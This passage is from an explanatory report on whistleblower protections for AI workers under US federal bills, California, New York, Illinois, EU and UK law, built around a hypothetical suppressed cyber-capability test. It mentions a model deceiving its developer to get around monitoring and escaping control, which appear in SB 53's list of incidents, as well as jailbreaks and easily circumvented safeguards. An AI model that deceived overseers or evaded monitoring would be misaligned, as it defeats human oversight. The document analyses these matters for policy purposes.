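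A company's conduct may violate state law, but the bill's protection for reporting violations covers only federal law. Gitau and colleagues want to add state laws on AI, and to let employees report to state regulators and attorneys general, because California, New York and other states have been legislating faster than Congress. They concede that this would create legal complications. For example, a federal court might have to decide whether an employee had reasonably interpreted a California statute that no California court had yet considered. The gap matters little when the breach also creates a serious danger, which the employee can report anyway, but it matters more when a company simply fails to publish a document that state law requires.

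In the outside-tester variant, protection depends on who pays the tester. The bill would protect a consultant whom the developer pays directly, as an independent contractor. A tester on the staff of an evaluation organisation would be protected against that organisation but probably not against the developer, because the bill defines an employer as someone who pays the covered person for work. Gitau and colleagues add that many evaluators work with developers through unpaid partnerships. These evaluators may see a developer report results selectively, or set up a test so that it predictably understates what a model can do. If they report it, the developer could refuse their organisation access to its next model, and the bill gives the organisation no claim of its own.

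Grassley has seen a narrow definition weaken a whistleblower law before. He helped write the protections in Sarbanes-Oxley. In 2010 he and Senator Patrick Leahy objected that more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 cases had been dismissed because the Labor Department read the law narrowly, many because the whistleblower worked for a public company's private subsidiary. Congress extended the law to subsidiaries that year. In *Lawson v. FMR* (2014) the Supreme Court held that it also covered employees of a public company's contractors.

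To avoid a repeat, Gitau and colleagues propose protecting anyone a company has given access to a non-public AI system, or to related safety information, under a written agreement. This would protect outside evaluators, but it might also cover business customers who sign an agreement to try an unreleased model. A customer whose access ended after a pricing dispute could then claim retaliation. Limiting the definition to people given access for testing or auditing would avoid most such claims.

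### Complaints and compensation

A whistleblower who suffered retaliation would first complain to the Secretary of Labor within 90 days, under procedures that Congress wrote for aviation workers. If the department did not reach a final decision within 180 days, the whistleblower could sue in federal court and ask for a jury, unless they had caused the delay in bad faith. The bill's own time limits run to several years but apply only to the lawsuit, so an employee who relied on them and missed the 90-day deadline might never reach court. The employer could not force the dispute into arbitration, where a private arbitrator decides it, usually out of public view.

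A whistleblower who won their case would get their job back with the same seniority. They would also receive twice the back pay owed, with interest, and compensation for other losses, including legal costs. The bill offers no bounty.

Double back pay may be worth less than it sounds, because AI companies pay much of their staff's compensation in equity. Gitau and colleagues cite self-reported figures that put median pay for an Anthropic engineer at about $557,000 a year, with 44 to 57 per cent of it in equity. If half is equity and a court counts only salary as back pay, doubling the salary for a lost year would give the engineer about $557,000. They would have earned the same by staying, or more if the shares had risen in the meantime.

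Courts have sometimes awarded stock options as damages in employment disputes. But they have also called such losses speculative, and in *Shah v. Skillz* a court held that stock options were not wages. Gitau and colleagues think the bill would probably let whistleblowers recover vested equity, but they want it to mention equity explicitly so that nobody has to report without knowing whether they could recover unvested shares. The bill also covers "post-employment" terms, so a threat to exclude a former employee from share sales, like the one in OpenAI's exit papers, could count as retaliation if the company made it because of a protected report.

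Under the bill, an employer that lost would pay the whistleblower but no fine. Gitau and colleagues suggest a civil penalty of up to 1 per cent of worldwide revenue for each violation, or up to $50 million for a company with revenue of $5 billion. They would also make wilful retaliation a crime, with up to five years in prison if the whistleblower had disclosed a substantial and specific danger. They intend the five-year maximum for aggravated offences, but the bill was written largely to protect disclosures of such dangers, so the maximum could apply in quite ordinary cases.

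Employees on work visas face a further threat, because many need their employer's sponsorship to stay in the country and the bill doesn't mention immigration status. A court might treat a withdrawn sponsorship as retaliation, but the employee could have to leave the United States long before it ruled. Gitau and colleagues propose work authorisation and a stay of removal for up to two years, renewable while the complaint is pending, for anyone who can credibly show that retaliation has put their status at risk. Some employees facing an ordinary dismissal might file weak complaints to gain time, and whether they succeeded would depend on how strictly officials applied the credibility test.

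### Going public

The bill does not protect employees who tell the press or the public. Gitau and colleagues would protect them in three situations: they have already reported the problem and nobody has acted within a reasonable time, they reasonably believe that the danger is imminent and serious, or they reasonably believe that official channels would be futile or lead to retaliation or concealment. The protection would not cover classified information.

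Federal employees already have some protection for disclosing information directly to the public, though such protection has been called unprecedented in American law. In *Department of Homeland Security v. MacLean* (2015), the Supreme Court sided with an air marshal who had told a reporter about a plan to cut security on flights. The proposed act would give private AI workers similar protection, with more conditions.

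For the cyber test, a tester could satisfy the condition about imminent danger on the day of release and go straight to a journalist with details that might help an attacker, without having told any agency. Congress could reduce this risk by protecting a public warning that a danger exists while leaving technical details to confidential reports.

### Progress in Congress

Bullock and Arnold thought in June 2025 that the bill was as likely to pass as any AI measure they had seen, given its bipartisan support and the lack of industry opposition. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* reports that 22 organisations wrote in support of the bill to Bill Cassidy, chairman of the Senate committee responsible for it. The bill had not become law by early December 2026. If Congress does not pass it before the two-year term ends in early January 2027, it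 will lapse and the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons submitted nearly identical protections as an amendment to the defence bill that Congress passes every year. The Congressional Record (2026) lists the amendment, number 6115, among more than 230 that senators submitted on 24 June. The Senate ordered it to lie on the table, meaning that senators could take it up later but had neither adopted nor rejected it. In August, Sayidali and colleagues still regarded the amendment as the protections' best chance of reaching a vote.

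### Other federal bills

Representative Jay Obernolte, who introduced the House version of Grassley's bill, and Representative Lori Trahan produced a much larger discussion draft, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*. Its whistleblower section keeps the earlier bill's complaint route and remedies but changes what people may report. It limits an "AI violation" to a breach of federal law and drops the separate protection for reporting security vulnerabilities. It also covers any lawful disclosure under two paragraphs of the Whistleblower Protection Act.

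Those paragraphs would add the "substantial and specific danger" standard without the condition about the company's response. They also protect reports of any violation of law, as well as people who help a colleague make a disclosure or refuse an illegal order, all of which Gitau and colleagues want to add to Grassley's bill in some form. But Congress wrote the paragraphs for federal employees, and a company could argue that its staff cannot make a disclosure under them. A court would probably reject that argument, because it would leave the added words with no effect, but the first private employee to rely on them would still take a risk that clearer drafting could remove.

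The draft would also create federal duties, which would give employees more violations to report. It provides for independent audits of large frontier developers and penalties of up to $1 million a day for a material misrepresentation in the report that a developer files after an audit. If the company in the cyber case repeated its misleading account of the test in that report, the tester could report a breach of federal law without having to argue about how dangerous the model was.

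In return, states could no longer enforce laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. The ban would last three years, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) calls the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but thinks the ban makes the current draft harmful on balance. If courts applied the ban to the whistleblower clauses in state AI laws, some employees could lose protections they already have.

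*Congress Moves at Tech Pace* reports that Obernolte and Trahan introduced the draft's core rules for frontier developers as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July 2026. Trahan has since revised it, and two stronger proposals have followed: Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares how the three proposals would test models and block dangerous releases, but does not discuss whistleblower clauses.

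Any of these bills could still affect whistleblowers if Congress also passed Grassley's, because his would protect reports of any federal violation connected with AI. The MONITOR Act would require government approval before a company released an advanced model. A developer that hid the cyber test to get approval would very likely be breaking federal law, and the tester could report that without showing a substantial danger or a poor response. The FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards, so it would create fewer such violations. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies, and a tester could speak to one directly. Most of that act's measures would not take effect for 18 months.

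## State laws in California, New York and Illinois

Because Congress has not passed the federal bill, employees who report AI dangers depend mostly on state law. California's law matters most because OpenAI and Anthropic are headquartered in San Francisco. Section 1102.5 of the state's Labor Code protects employees in every industry who report something they have reasonable cause to believe violates the law. They can report it to a government or law enforcement agency, someone with authority over them, or a colleague with authority to investigate or correct the problem.

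*Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, from the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), identifies two gaps in this section. The section doesn't cover contractors, although frontier developers often use them to attack models and run safety evaluations. It also doesn't protect an employee who reports a serious danger when no law has been broken. It would therefore not protect the tester in the lawful-release variant of the suppressed cyber test, where the company violated no statute.

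### Who can report a danger under SB 53

California's *Senate Bill No. 53*, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 29 September 2025, partly fills the second gap. It applies to companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. In January 2026, LawAI counted only two companies publicly known to meet this threshold, OpenAI and xAI. Employees of other developers might need confidential training figures to find out whether the act covers their employer.

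SB 53 protects reports of danger only if they come from a "covered employee", meaning one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". The act lists four kinds of incident:

- someone steals or tampers with a model's weights, causing death, injury or loss of property;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and does harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, and someone dies or is hurt;
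- a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk.

Under California's act, a covered employee can report a danger before any incident has happened. The act's list of incidents only defines whose job it covers. Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, reads the list as a condition for reporting and objects that a concern should not have to end in such dramatic events first.

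The tester in the cyber case is a covered employee because assessing such risks is the tester's job. It is less clear whether other staff are covered. LawAI suggests that a broad reading of the definition would include everyone who works on information security, since they all help guard the model weights. A narrow reading would include only the team that deals with catastrophic risks, which would exclude many of the Anthropic employees who read the full Risk Reports.

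This act, too, excludes contractors, though LawAI thinks a contractor who works full-time for one company on a long contract might persuade a court they are really an employee. The act does not mention former employees.

### The catastrophic-risk threshold

A covered employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety resulting from a "catastrophic risk". The act defines that as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. A fall in a company's share value doesn't count as damage.

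In that incident, the model must also give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escape the control of its developer or user, or carry out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft with no meaningful human oversight.

The danger in the cyber test probably falls short of the act's threshold, unless the tester can argue that the loss of power or water could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. Even then, LawAI reads the act as excluding any attack that a human directs the model to make, however large. The wording may still cover some of these attacks, because a person who jailbreaks a model, names a target and walks away is arguably not supervising it. But a court might reject that argument, so a tester who relied on it would be risking their job.

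LawAI also worries that employees will stay silent because they cannot work out how much harm a new kind of risk would do. This part of the act doesn't cover a danger that might kill 49 people, or one that might kill hundreds in separate accidents. The reasonable-cause standard helps a little, since employees need grounds for their estimate but not proof. However, a safety test that measures what a model can do won't necessarily provide an estimate of how many people would die.

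### When a misleading statement is itself a violation

Employees can also report breaches of SB 53 itself, without having to estimate a death toll. A frontier developer may not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or about how it manages that risk. A large frontier developer, defined as one with annual revenue above $500 million, must also publish a safety framework, comply with it and make no misleading statement about its compliance. It must publish summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments and their results by the time it releases a new model.

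Covered employees can report a breach of these duties under SB 53. Other employees can do so under section 1102.5, because the breach violates state law. According to LawAI, this is the first time employees have been protected for correcting companies' statements about their safety frameworks, though they may make these corrections only to the authorities.

Suppose the company in the cyber case announces that its tests found no serious ability to attack computer systems, and that it has applied every safeguard its framework requires. The first claim is false, but if the danger is below the threshold, the company can argue the claim was not about catastrophic risk. The second claim is about compliance. If the framework requires effective safeguards before release, and the company's staff think the safeguards are easy to circumvent, the tester has reasonable cause to believe that the company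 has broken the law. The tester can then take the internal results and the public statement to the Attorney General, who can compare them.

The lawful-release variant is therefore much narrower in California than it was in mid-2025. For a large developer, it now arises only when a misleading statement is about something other than catastrophic risk or the developer's framework. The broken-commitment variant has also changed, because a large developer that breaches its own framework now breaks state law.

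The new duty has a loophole because it applies only to the framework that the act requires. OpenAI, for example, could argue that it is not bound by a promise found only in its older, voluntary *Preparedness Framework*. A company can also change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

Reporting a violation has two other advantages over reporting a danger. The tester has a much better claim to the federal immunity for disclosing trade secrets, which does not cover reports of danger alone. The Attorney General can also sue over a violation. LawAI finds that if no one has broken the law, the Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene, and the state's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the companies' incident reports, has no clear power to make a company change anything.

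The company's best defence would be an exception for statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. It may be able to defend an optimistic summary as one fair reading of ambiguous scores, but this would be harder if its staff had written down their doubts about the safeguards.

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes the thinking behind SB 53 as trusting companies to design their own precautions and disclose the evidence, while government bodies verify their claims. A state office can't verify much from the published summary alone, but an employee who has the raw results can tell it where to look.

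### The internal channel and the remedies

Large developers must run an internal channel through which covered employees can report anonymously. The company must send monthly updates to whoever made a report, and share reports and responses with its officers and directors at least once a quarter, except any whom a report accuses. LawAI thinks employees who are not covered can most likely use the channel to report violations.

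The timetable is slow, given how quickly OpenAI released Astra. A developer could comply fully without telling its directors about a report until nearly three months after an employee made it.

The act lets employees use the reporting channel in good faith, but it protects them from retaliation only if they had reasonable cause. LawAI points out that an employee who properly used the channel to report a sincere but poorly supported suspicion would have no claim under the act if the company identified and punished them.

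SB 53 bans, rather than just voids, contracts that stop covered employees from making protected reports. But it is unclear whether someone who signed an exit agreement like OpenAI's could rely on the ban after leaving, because they would no longer be an employee with responsibilities at the company.

In a lawsuit, the employee only has to show that the report contributed to the punishment. The developer must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same anyway. A judge can order temporary relief if there is reasonable cause to believe that a violation has occurred, and must consider whether other employees would be afraid to speak without it. The order can take effect without waiting for an appeal. An employee paid largely in equity might gain more from an order that keeps them in their job than from damages years later, because their shares could keep vesting.

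Luskin complains that SB 53 provides for legal fees but does not specify back pay, compensation or punitive damages, sets no proper time limit for suing, and lets companies require arbitration. These omissions will probably cause litigation, but whistleblowers can still use the remedies in other California laws in addition to those in SB 53, and LawAI expects those who win to recover damages. Luskin also notes that California courts already let employees sue over dismissals that violate public policy, without meeting any of SB 53's thresholds. The state can fine a company at most $10,000 for retaliation, which is too little to matter to a large developer.

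### How the bill changed

The March 2025 version of SB 53 covered only whistleblowers and a public computing cluster called CalCompute. Legislators later added the safety frameworks and the ban on misleading statements, and they were still revising the bill the month Newsom signed it. The California Legislature's *Senate Third Reading* (2025), an analysis of the 2 September text, describes a requirement that operators of computing clusters collect information about their customers, but the enacted law has no such requirement.

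Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that the late changes also narrowed who was eligible for whistleblower protections and weakened safeguards that critics had sought. Luskin lists contractors, consultants, external auditors and employees outside risk work among those left out.

In the findings that open the act, the legislature only partly answers these critics. It calls whistleblower protections a key instrument of transparency. It also stresses the need to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier, which explains why the act applies only above a certain amount of computing power, and it concedes that more legislation may be necessary. The findings include no reason for protecting only risk staff.

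One reason to limit protection to people responsible for handling critical incidents, according to LawAI, is that they are usually best placed to judge a danger, so their reports should be better informed. A smaller group also means fewer people who might take details of a dangerous capability outside the company. This is a fair argument for excluding sales staff but a poor one for excluding contractors, because a contract red-teamer who spent a month attacking the model knows far more about it than an employee who read the summary.

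### New York's general law

Lawyers disagree about which states protect employees who report a danger when no law has been broken. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes New York as having no whistleblower provisions, while LawAI treats New York's protections as broader than California's. The statutes support LawAI. New York's frontier-AI law has no whistleblower provisions, but other New York statutes protect these employees.

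New York's general whistleblower law is section 740 of its Labor Law, *Retaliatory action by employers; prohibition*. It protects employees who report a practice they reasonably believe either violates the law or poses a "substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety". The old wording, reproduced in Bond, Schoeneck & King's *Old Labor Law Section 740*, required a violation that also created such a danger, so older guides to New York law are wrong on this point.

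Section 740 would probably protect the tester in the lawful-release variant. Crippled infrastructure is very likely a danger to health or safety, though tens of millions of dollars in damage alone is not, and the section has no 50-person threshold. The tester could report to a supervisor or to a wide range of public bodies, including any member of Congress or of the state legislature.

Before going to a public body, an employee must normally make a good-faith effort to tell a supervisor and give the employer a reasonable chance to correct the problem. This requirement doesn't apply if the danger is imminent and serious, or if the employee reasonably believes that the company would destroy or conceal evidence or that the supervisor already knows and won't act. The company in the cyber case had the results and released the model anyway, so the tester could probably go straight to an agency.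 Congress could use the same rule and exceptions in the federal bill.

The section covers former employees and individual contractors. In the outside-tester variant, it would protect a specialist whom the developer hired directly, but it probably would not give an evaluation company's employee a claim against the developer. A whistleblower has two years to sue and can ask for a jury, reinstatement, lost pay and, if the employer acted wilfully, punitive damages. A judge can make an employee whose case had no basis pay the employer's legal fees.

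New York's frontier-AI law creates new violations that employees can report under section 740 once the law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. None of the ten sections of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026) is about whistleblowers, but the act contains the same ban on misleading statements as SB 53.

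An earlier draft of the RAISE Act had a whistleblower section that covered contractors, unpaid advisers and corporate officers. It let them report a risk of "critical harm" (at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage) to the Attorney General even if the developer had obeyed the law. Most employees lost little when the section was removed, because section 740 has no such threshold. Unpaid advisers probably lost the most, since section 740 covers people who work for pay.

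### Illinois

The Illinois General Assembly's *Whistleblower Act* also protects employees who report a danger even if no law was broken. Until the end of 2024, it covered only reports of violations. It now covers an employee who believes in good faith that a practice breaks the law or poses a substantial and specific danger to employees, public health or safety. Good faith is easier to show than reasonable belief, and the employee doesn't have to tell a supervisor before going to an agency.

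The act also protects reports to more people inside and near the company. It names board members as recipients, while the federal bill is unclear about whether they count. It also covers reports to a supervisor at an organisation that has a contract with the employer, if the supervisor tells the employer. Under that wording, a developer's employee could tell the head of a visiting evaluation team about a suppressed result and still be protected, if the evaluator had a contract with the developer and passed the concern on to it.

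An employee who wins can get reinstatement, back pay with 9 per cent interest, up to $10,000 in extra damages and a $10,000 penalty that the employer pays to them. The Attorney General can also sue.

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's frontier-AI law on 6 July 2026 (Dougherty, 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* takes effect on 1 January 2027, though large developers need not have a safety framework until 2028. The act copies the definition of a covered employee and the catastrophic-risk threshold from California's SB 53. Both laws require an anonymous reporting channel with monthly updates and quarterly summaries, although the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine presents the Illinois channel as an advance on California. The law firm Wilson Sonsini more accurately describes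 the Illinois provisions as closely tracking California's.

The new act adds little protection for an employee who wants to report a danger, because the older Whistleblower Act already covers many more people and much smaller dangers. The new act also lacks SB 53's rules on the burden of proof and creates no right to sue, so a whistleblower would have to bring the case under the Whistleblower Act. Its most notable provision amends that older act to protect any employee who discloses a violation of the AI law in good faith. Unlike the neighbouring provisions on danger and general lawbreaking, the amendment does not specify who must receive the report. Read literally, it would protect an employee who told a journalist that the company had misdescribed a safety test, though a court might decide that legislators did not intend such broad protection.

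The act also seems to contain a drafting mistake. Its public-records exemption for whistleblowers' reports cites section 30, but the whistleblower rules are in section 20. A developer that wanted to know who had reported it could request the reports, and the state would have to persuade a court to overlook the mistake or find another exemption.

### Use of the laws in 2026

California's SB 53 was the only one of four state AI laws that employees could use throughout 2026. The New York and Illinois laws were not yet in effect that year. Connecticut has passed a similar law, and its ban on retaliation starts on 1 October 2026, according to Wilson Sonsini.

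Outsiders cannot easily tell how often employees report dangers. California exempts covered employees' reports from its public-records law, and the Attorney General's first yearly summary is not due until 2027. The legislature and the governor will receive it with the information anonymised and combined. SB 53 requires the summary to include only covered employees' reports that the Attorney General has reviewed. It may therefore leave out warnings that went to a federal agency or stayed inside a company, as well as reports that other employees made under section 1102.5.

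## European Union protections

European Union law protects a much wider range of people than the state laws in the last section, which cover people who work for a developer and sometimes its contractors. However, it requires protection mainly for reports that someone has broken a rule. *Directive (EU) 2019/1937* (2019), usually called the Whistleblower Directive, sets minimum standards that member states had to write into national law by December 2021, and some have gone further.

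In a mid-2025 guide to the directive for AI workers, Koivula and Koch found that every member state had adopted a law to implement it. They also cite a 2024 review in which the European Commission found that several of these laws fell short on what people could report and how well they were protected. These faults matter because an employee generally can't enforce a directive against a private company and has to rely on the national law.

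### Breaches and people

The directive covers breaches of EU law in ten listed areas, including product safety, public health, consumer protection, data protection and network security. It also covers breaches affecting the EU's finances or internal market. A breach is an act or omission that is unlawful or that defeats the purpose of the rules. If a rule requires a company to test for a danger and the company runs a test too weak to find it, an employee could therefore argue that the company has defeated the rule's purpose, even if it has followed the wording.

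Whistleblowers need reasonable grounds to believe that their information is true and falls within the directive's scope. They can report a suspicion, an attempt to conceal a breach, or a breach that is very likely to happen. A tester could therefore report an unlawful release before it happens.

Protection covers employees, the self-employed, shareholders, board members, volunteers, trainees and anyone working under the direction of a contractor or supplier. It continues after they leave, and it extends to job applicants who learn of a breach during recruitment. Colleagues and relatives who could face retaliation for the report are also protected, as are organisations that the reporter owns or works for.

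An outside tester who reports a suppressed cyber test result would have a much easier case in the EU than in the United States. The directive lets people report a breach at another organisation they deal with through work, and it counts cancelling a contract for goods or services as retaliation. If a developer dropped an evaluation company because one of its testers had reported the result, both the tester and the company could have a claim. Refusing to share the next model with an unpaid evaluator is less clearly retaliation, but the directive's definition covers any unjustified detriment connected with work.

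### Reporting inside, outside and in public

Companies with 50 or more workers must run an internal reporting channel. They must acknowledge a report within seven days, give it to an impartial person or department, and, within three months of acknowledging it, tell the whistleblower what they are doing about it. Each member state must also name authorities to receive reports made outside the company. These authorities must also acknowledge a report within seven days and respond within three months, or six in justified cases.

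Whistleblowers can report internally or go directly to the authorities. Member states should encourage them to try the internal channel first where it would work and they see no risk of retaliation, but can't require them to. States may decide whether companies and authorities have to accept anonymous reports. Someone who reports anonymously and is later identified is still protected.

Protection is harder to get for going public. The person must ordinarily have reported to an authority first, either directly or after reporting to the company, and have seen no appropriate action by the deadline. A model released as quickly as Astra would be on sale long before that deadline.

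The directive waives the wait if the reporter reasonably believes that the breach may be an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, such as a risk of irreversible damage. It also waives the wait if an outside report would probably lead to retaliation or achieve little, for instance because someone might destroy the evidence. The tester in the cyber case could make a good argument for imminent danger, since the model is already on sale and can attack critical infrastructure.

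Even then, the directive protects only disclosures that the whistleblower reasonably believes are necessary to reveal the breach. It would probably protect an employee who tells a newspaper that the safeguards fail, but not one who publishes the working attack.

### The burden of proof and secrecy

An employee who sues only has to show that they made a report and then suffered a detriment. The court must then presume that the detriment was retaliation unless the employer proves it had duly justified grounds. Under California's SB 53, by contrast, the employee must first show that the report contributed to the detriment.

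The directive also deals with contracts like those that kept OpenAI's former staff quiet. A whistleblower who meets its conditions does not breach any restriction on disclosure and is not liable for revealing trade secrets. No agreement can waive these rights, and an employer can't force a dispute over them into arbitration. Member states must penalise anyone who hinders a report, retaliates or brings vexatious lawsuits, as well as anyone who knowingly reports false information. The directive does not excuse a separate crime committed to get the evidence, so a tester who broke into a colleague's account could still face prosecution.

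### How Article 87 brings in AI

The EU's AI Act is a regulation that applies directly in every member state. Its Article 87 is a single sentence that applies the directive to reports of infringements of the act and to the people who make them. The provision took effect on 2 August 2026. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 87* reproduces the text.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), part of a package known as the Digital Omnibus, amended the AI Act that July but did not change Article 87 or its starting date. It postponed most duties for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in hiring, to December 2027 or August 2028, so employees have fewer breaches to report until then. It did not postpone the duties on developers of general-purpose models.

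Some AI workers may have had protection before August 2026. AIWI, which Koch founded, argues in *EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced* (2025) that the AI Act is a product safety law, and the directive already covered product safety. The argument is plausible, but an employee who relied on it would have risked losing their job if it turned out to be wrong.

For the most capable models, Article 55 of the act requires developers to evaluate the model, assess and reduce "systemic" risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. This largely rules out the scenario in which the release breaks no law, if the company sells such a model in Europe. If staff thought the safeguards were easy to circumvent, the tester has reasonable grounds to report that the company failed to reduce a serious risk, without having to meet SB 53's catastrophic-risk threshold.

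EU protections have a gap before a model is released. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the act, shows that the act still excludes research, testing and development on a model before the developer places it on the market. A tester can report that a planned release would very probably break the law, but if the company keeps the model for its own use, there may be no breach to report. Koivula and Koch also thought it unclear whether the directive would cover risks that arise only from internal deployment. This omission is serious because developers' strongest models are often internal.

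### The AI Office's reporting tool

The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models, opened a reporting channel for insiders on 24 November 2025. According to the Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, anyone with a professional connection to a model's developer can use the channel to send a report and documents in any EU language. They can stay anonymous and still answer follow-up questions through a secure inbox.

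eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* gives the timetable. The office confirms receipt within seven working days, says within 14 whether it can handle the case, and reports on its follow-up within three months, or six in exceptional cases. AIWI, which gave limited advice on the channel's policies, adds that three designated staff members receive all the reports and need the reporter's consent to share identifying information with third parties.

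The European Commission's whistleblower tool for the AI Act offered confidentiality but no new legal protection for its first eight months. Creatives Unite's *Commission launches Whistleblower Tool for AI Act* (2025) reports the Commission's warning that people who broke a non-disclosure agreement to use the tool would not be legally protected before 2 August 2026. Since that date, they have been protected if they otherwise qualify. The EU Whistleblower Directive treats a report to an EU body like one to a national authority, so a reporter should not lose protection by going straight to the AI Office.

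The Commission's page on the tool does not give the number of reports received or investigations opened. Each year, member states must send the Commission any statistics they have on reports to their own authorities, but this duty does not apply to the AI Office.

### What the AI Office can do with a report

The AI Office has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) noted that by late November the Commission was also questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

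In the cyber case, the office could demand the test results and access to the model, and compare both with the public statement. It could fine the company and, if necessary, restrict the model's availability on the European market or withdraw it. The July amendments added powers over products that a developer builds on its own model, such as a chatbot. Officials can enter the company's business premises, copy records, question staff and order the company to preserve its data. They can enter only premises in the EU, so the office depends on the company to hand over papers kept in San Francisco. A tester who could name the right document would make it much harder for the company to leave it out.

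The evaluation unit has too few staff. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) put the number at 36 just before the enforcement powers took effect. Investigations also carry some risk for the reporter, because a company under investigation for such a product has a right to see the office's file. This right does not cover confidential information, but if only three people ran the test, the company may be able to work out who reported it from the questions alone.

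### What the code of practice asks

Developers can sign and follow the voluntary general-purpose AI code of practice to show that they meet their duties under the act. Its safety chapter applies only to the few companies with the most advanced models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code in 2025, while Meta refused.

Under Measure 8.3 of the code, signatories should promote a "healthy risk culture". One example, which the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Reporting Culture Whistleblowing Track Record* (2025) quotes, is telling workers every year about the company's whistleblower protection policy and making it easy to find. The code's list also includes not retaliating against workers who give the authorities information about systemic risks, if the workers reasonably believe the information is true.

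That wording is broader than the directive because it covers risks even where nobody has broken a rule and isn't limited to workers in Europe. But it is only an example of a healthy culture, and a signatory could point to other examples instead. A fired employee could not sue the signatory under the code but could tell the AI Office, which might then doubt that the company was complying with the code.

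### San Francisco, Dublin and Paris

The AI Act binds any company that places a model on the European market, wherever it is based, and AIWI confirms that an employee in California can use the AI Office's tool. But the employee gets no EU protection from retaliation; Koivula and Koch say that protection depends on a working relationship governed by EU law.

In American law, neither SB 53 nor the federal immunity for trade secrets covers a report to officials in Brussels. AIWI notes that the tester might qualify for the SEC's protection if the company had misled its investors, but the tester would have to report to the SEC separately. A cautious tester would report to the Attorney General first and get legal advice before sending anything to the AI Office.

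A tester employed in Dublin or Paris has the full set of rights, and national law gives both more protection than the directive requires. Ireland's Protected Disclosures Act covers dangers to anyone's health or safety, and French law covers threats to the public interest, even when no EU law has been breached. These broader grounds could help an employee report a dangerous model that the company was using only internally.

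Finding the right national office may still take effort. In mid-2025, Koivula and Koch found that Ireland had not yet designated a specialist body to receive reports about AI, leaving its general Protected Disclosures Commissioner as the remaining option. In France, the Defender of Rights, an independent authority, can redirect reports that fall outside its remit.

A tester who wins in a European court may still not recover everything they lost. The directive provides for full compensation under national law, but a tester in Dublin may hold shares in an American parent company that decides who can sell them. The larger limit is that many of the people who run the most sensitive tests at OpenAI and Anthropic probably work in California, outside the EU's protection.

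### The United Kingdom

Google DeepMind is based in London, and the United Kingdom never had to adopt the directive because it left the EU before the deadline. The UK's own rules, which Parliament added in 1998 to the Employment Rights Act 1996, are older and in one respect broader. A worker who reasonably believes that someone's health or safety is likely to be endangered, and thinks reporting it is in the public interest, can do so even if no law has been broken. This would probably cover the lawful-release variant. Any contract term that tries to prevent a protected disclosure is void, and compensation for an unfair dismissal over such a disclosure has no upper limit. However, the rules protect fewer groups of people than the EU's and generally leave out job applicants and the genuinely self-employed. Workers can report to their employer or to the officially listed regulator for the relevant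 field, and face stricter conditions if they go to the press.

### Why the EU pays no bounty

The AI Office offers no reward, and the directive doesn't require one. It lets member states give whistleblowers financial assistance and psychological support during legal proceedings, which can limit their losses but won't leave them better off.

French law shows the moral objection to paying whistleblowers most clearly. Its 2016 definition of a whistleblower required the person to act without self-interest. Legislators relaxed this in 2022, but the definition still excludes anyone who reports in return for direct financial payment. If the EU introduced a bounty and France kept this definition, a tester in France who accepted the bounty might lose the protection of French law. France does, however, pay informants who expose tax fraud.

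In 2014, when the United Kingdom was still a member state, the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority advised Parliament against copying the American programme, for more practical reasons. They had seen no evidence that it produced more or better reports, and they expected it to be costly to run. They also noted that it paid only the few people whose information led to large fines, and worried that it could encourage malicious reports and undermine companies' internal reporting channels.

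The small number of people who get paid is a good reason to protect everyone else as well, but not a reason to refuse to pay anyone. Malicious reports are less of a worry where an agency can check the claim against test records. The EU's 2014 regulation on market abuse already lets member states pay for new information that leads to a penalty, provided the informant had no existing duty to report it. A similar condition would be awkward for AI, because safety testers often have a duty to report dangers to their employer. The money would also need a new legal basis, because the fines the AI Office collects under the July amendments go into the EU's general budget.

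## Internal channels, dismissals and the proof of retaliation

Whistleblowers usually report to their employer first, as all six did in AIWI's sample of named cases. Whether anyone acts on the report depends largely on the company's reporting channel. An employee who loses their job after using that channel may have to prove that this was retaliation.

### The channels developers offer

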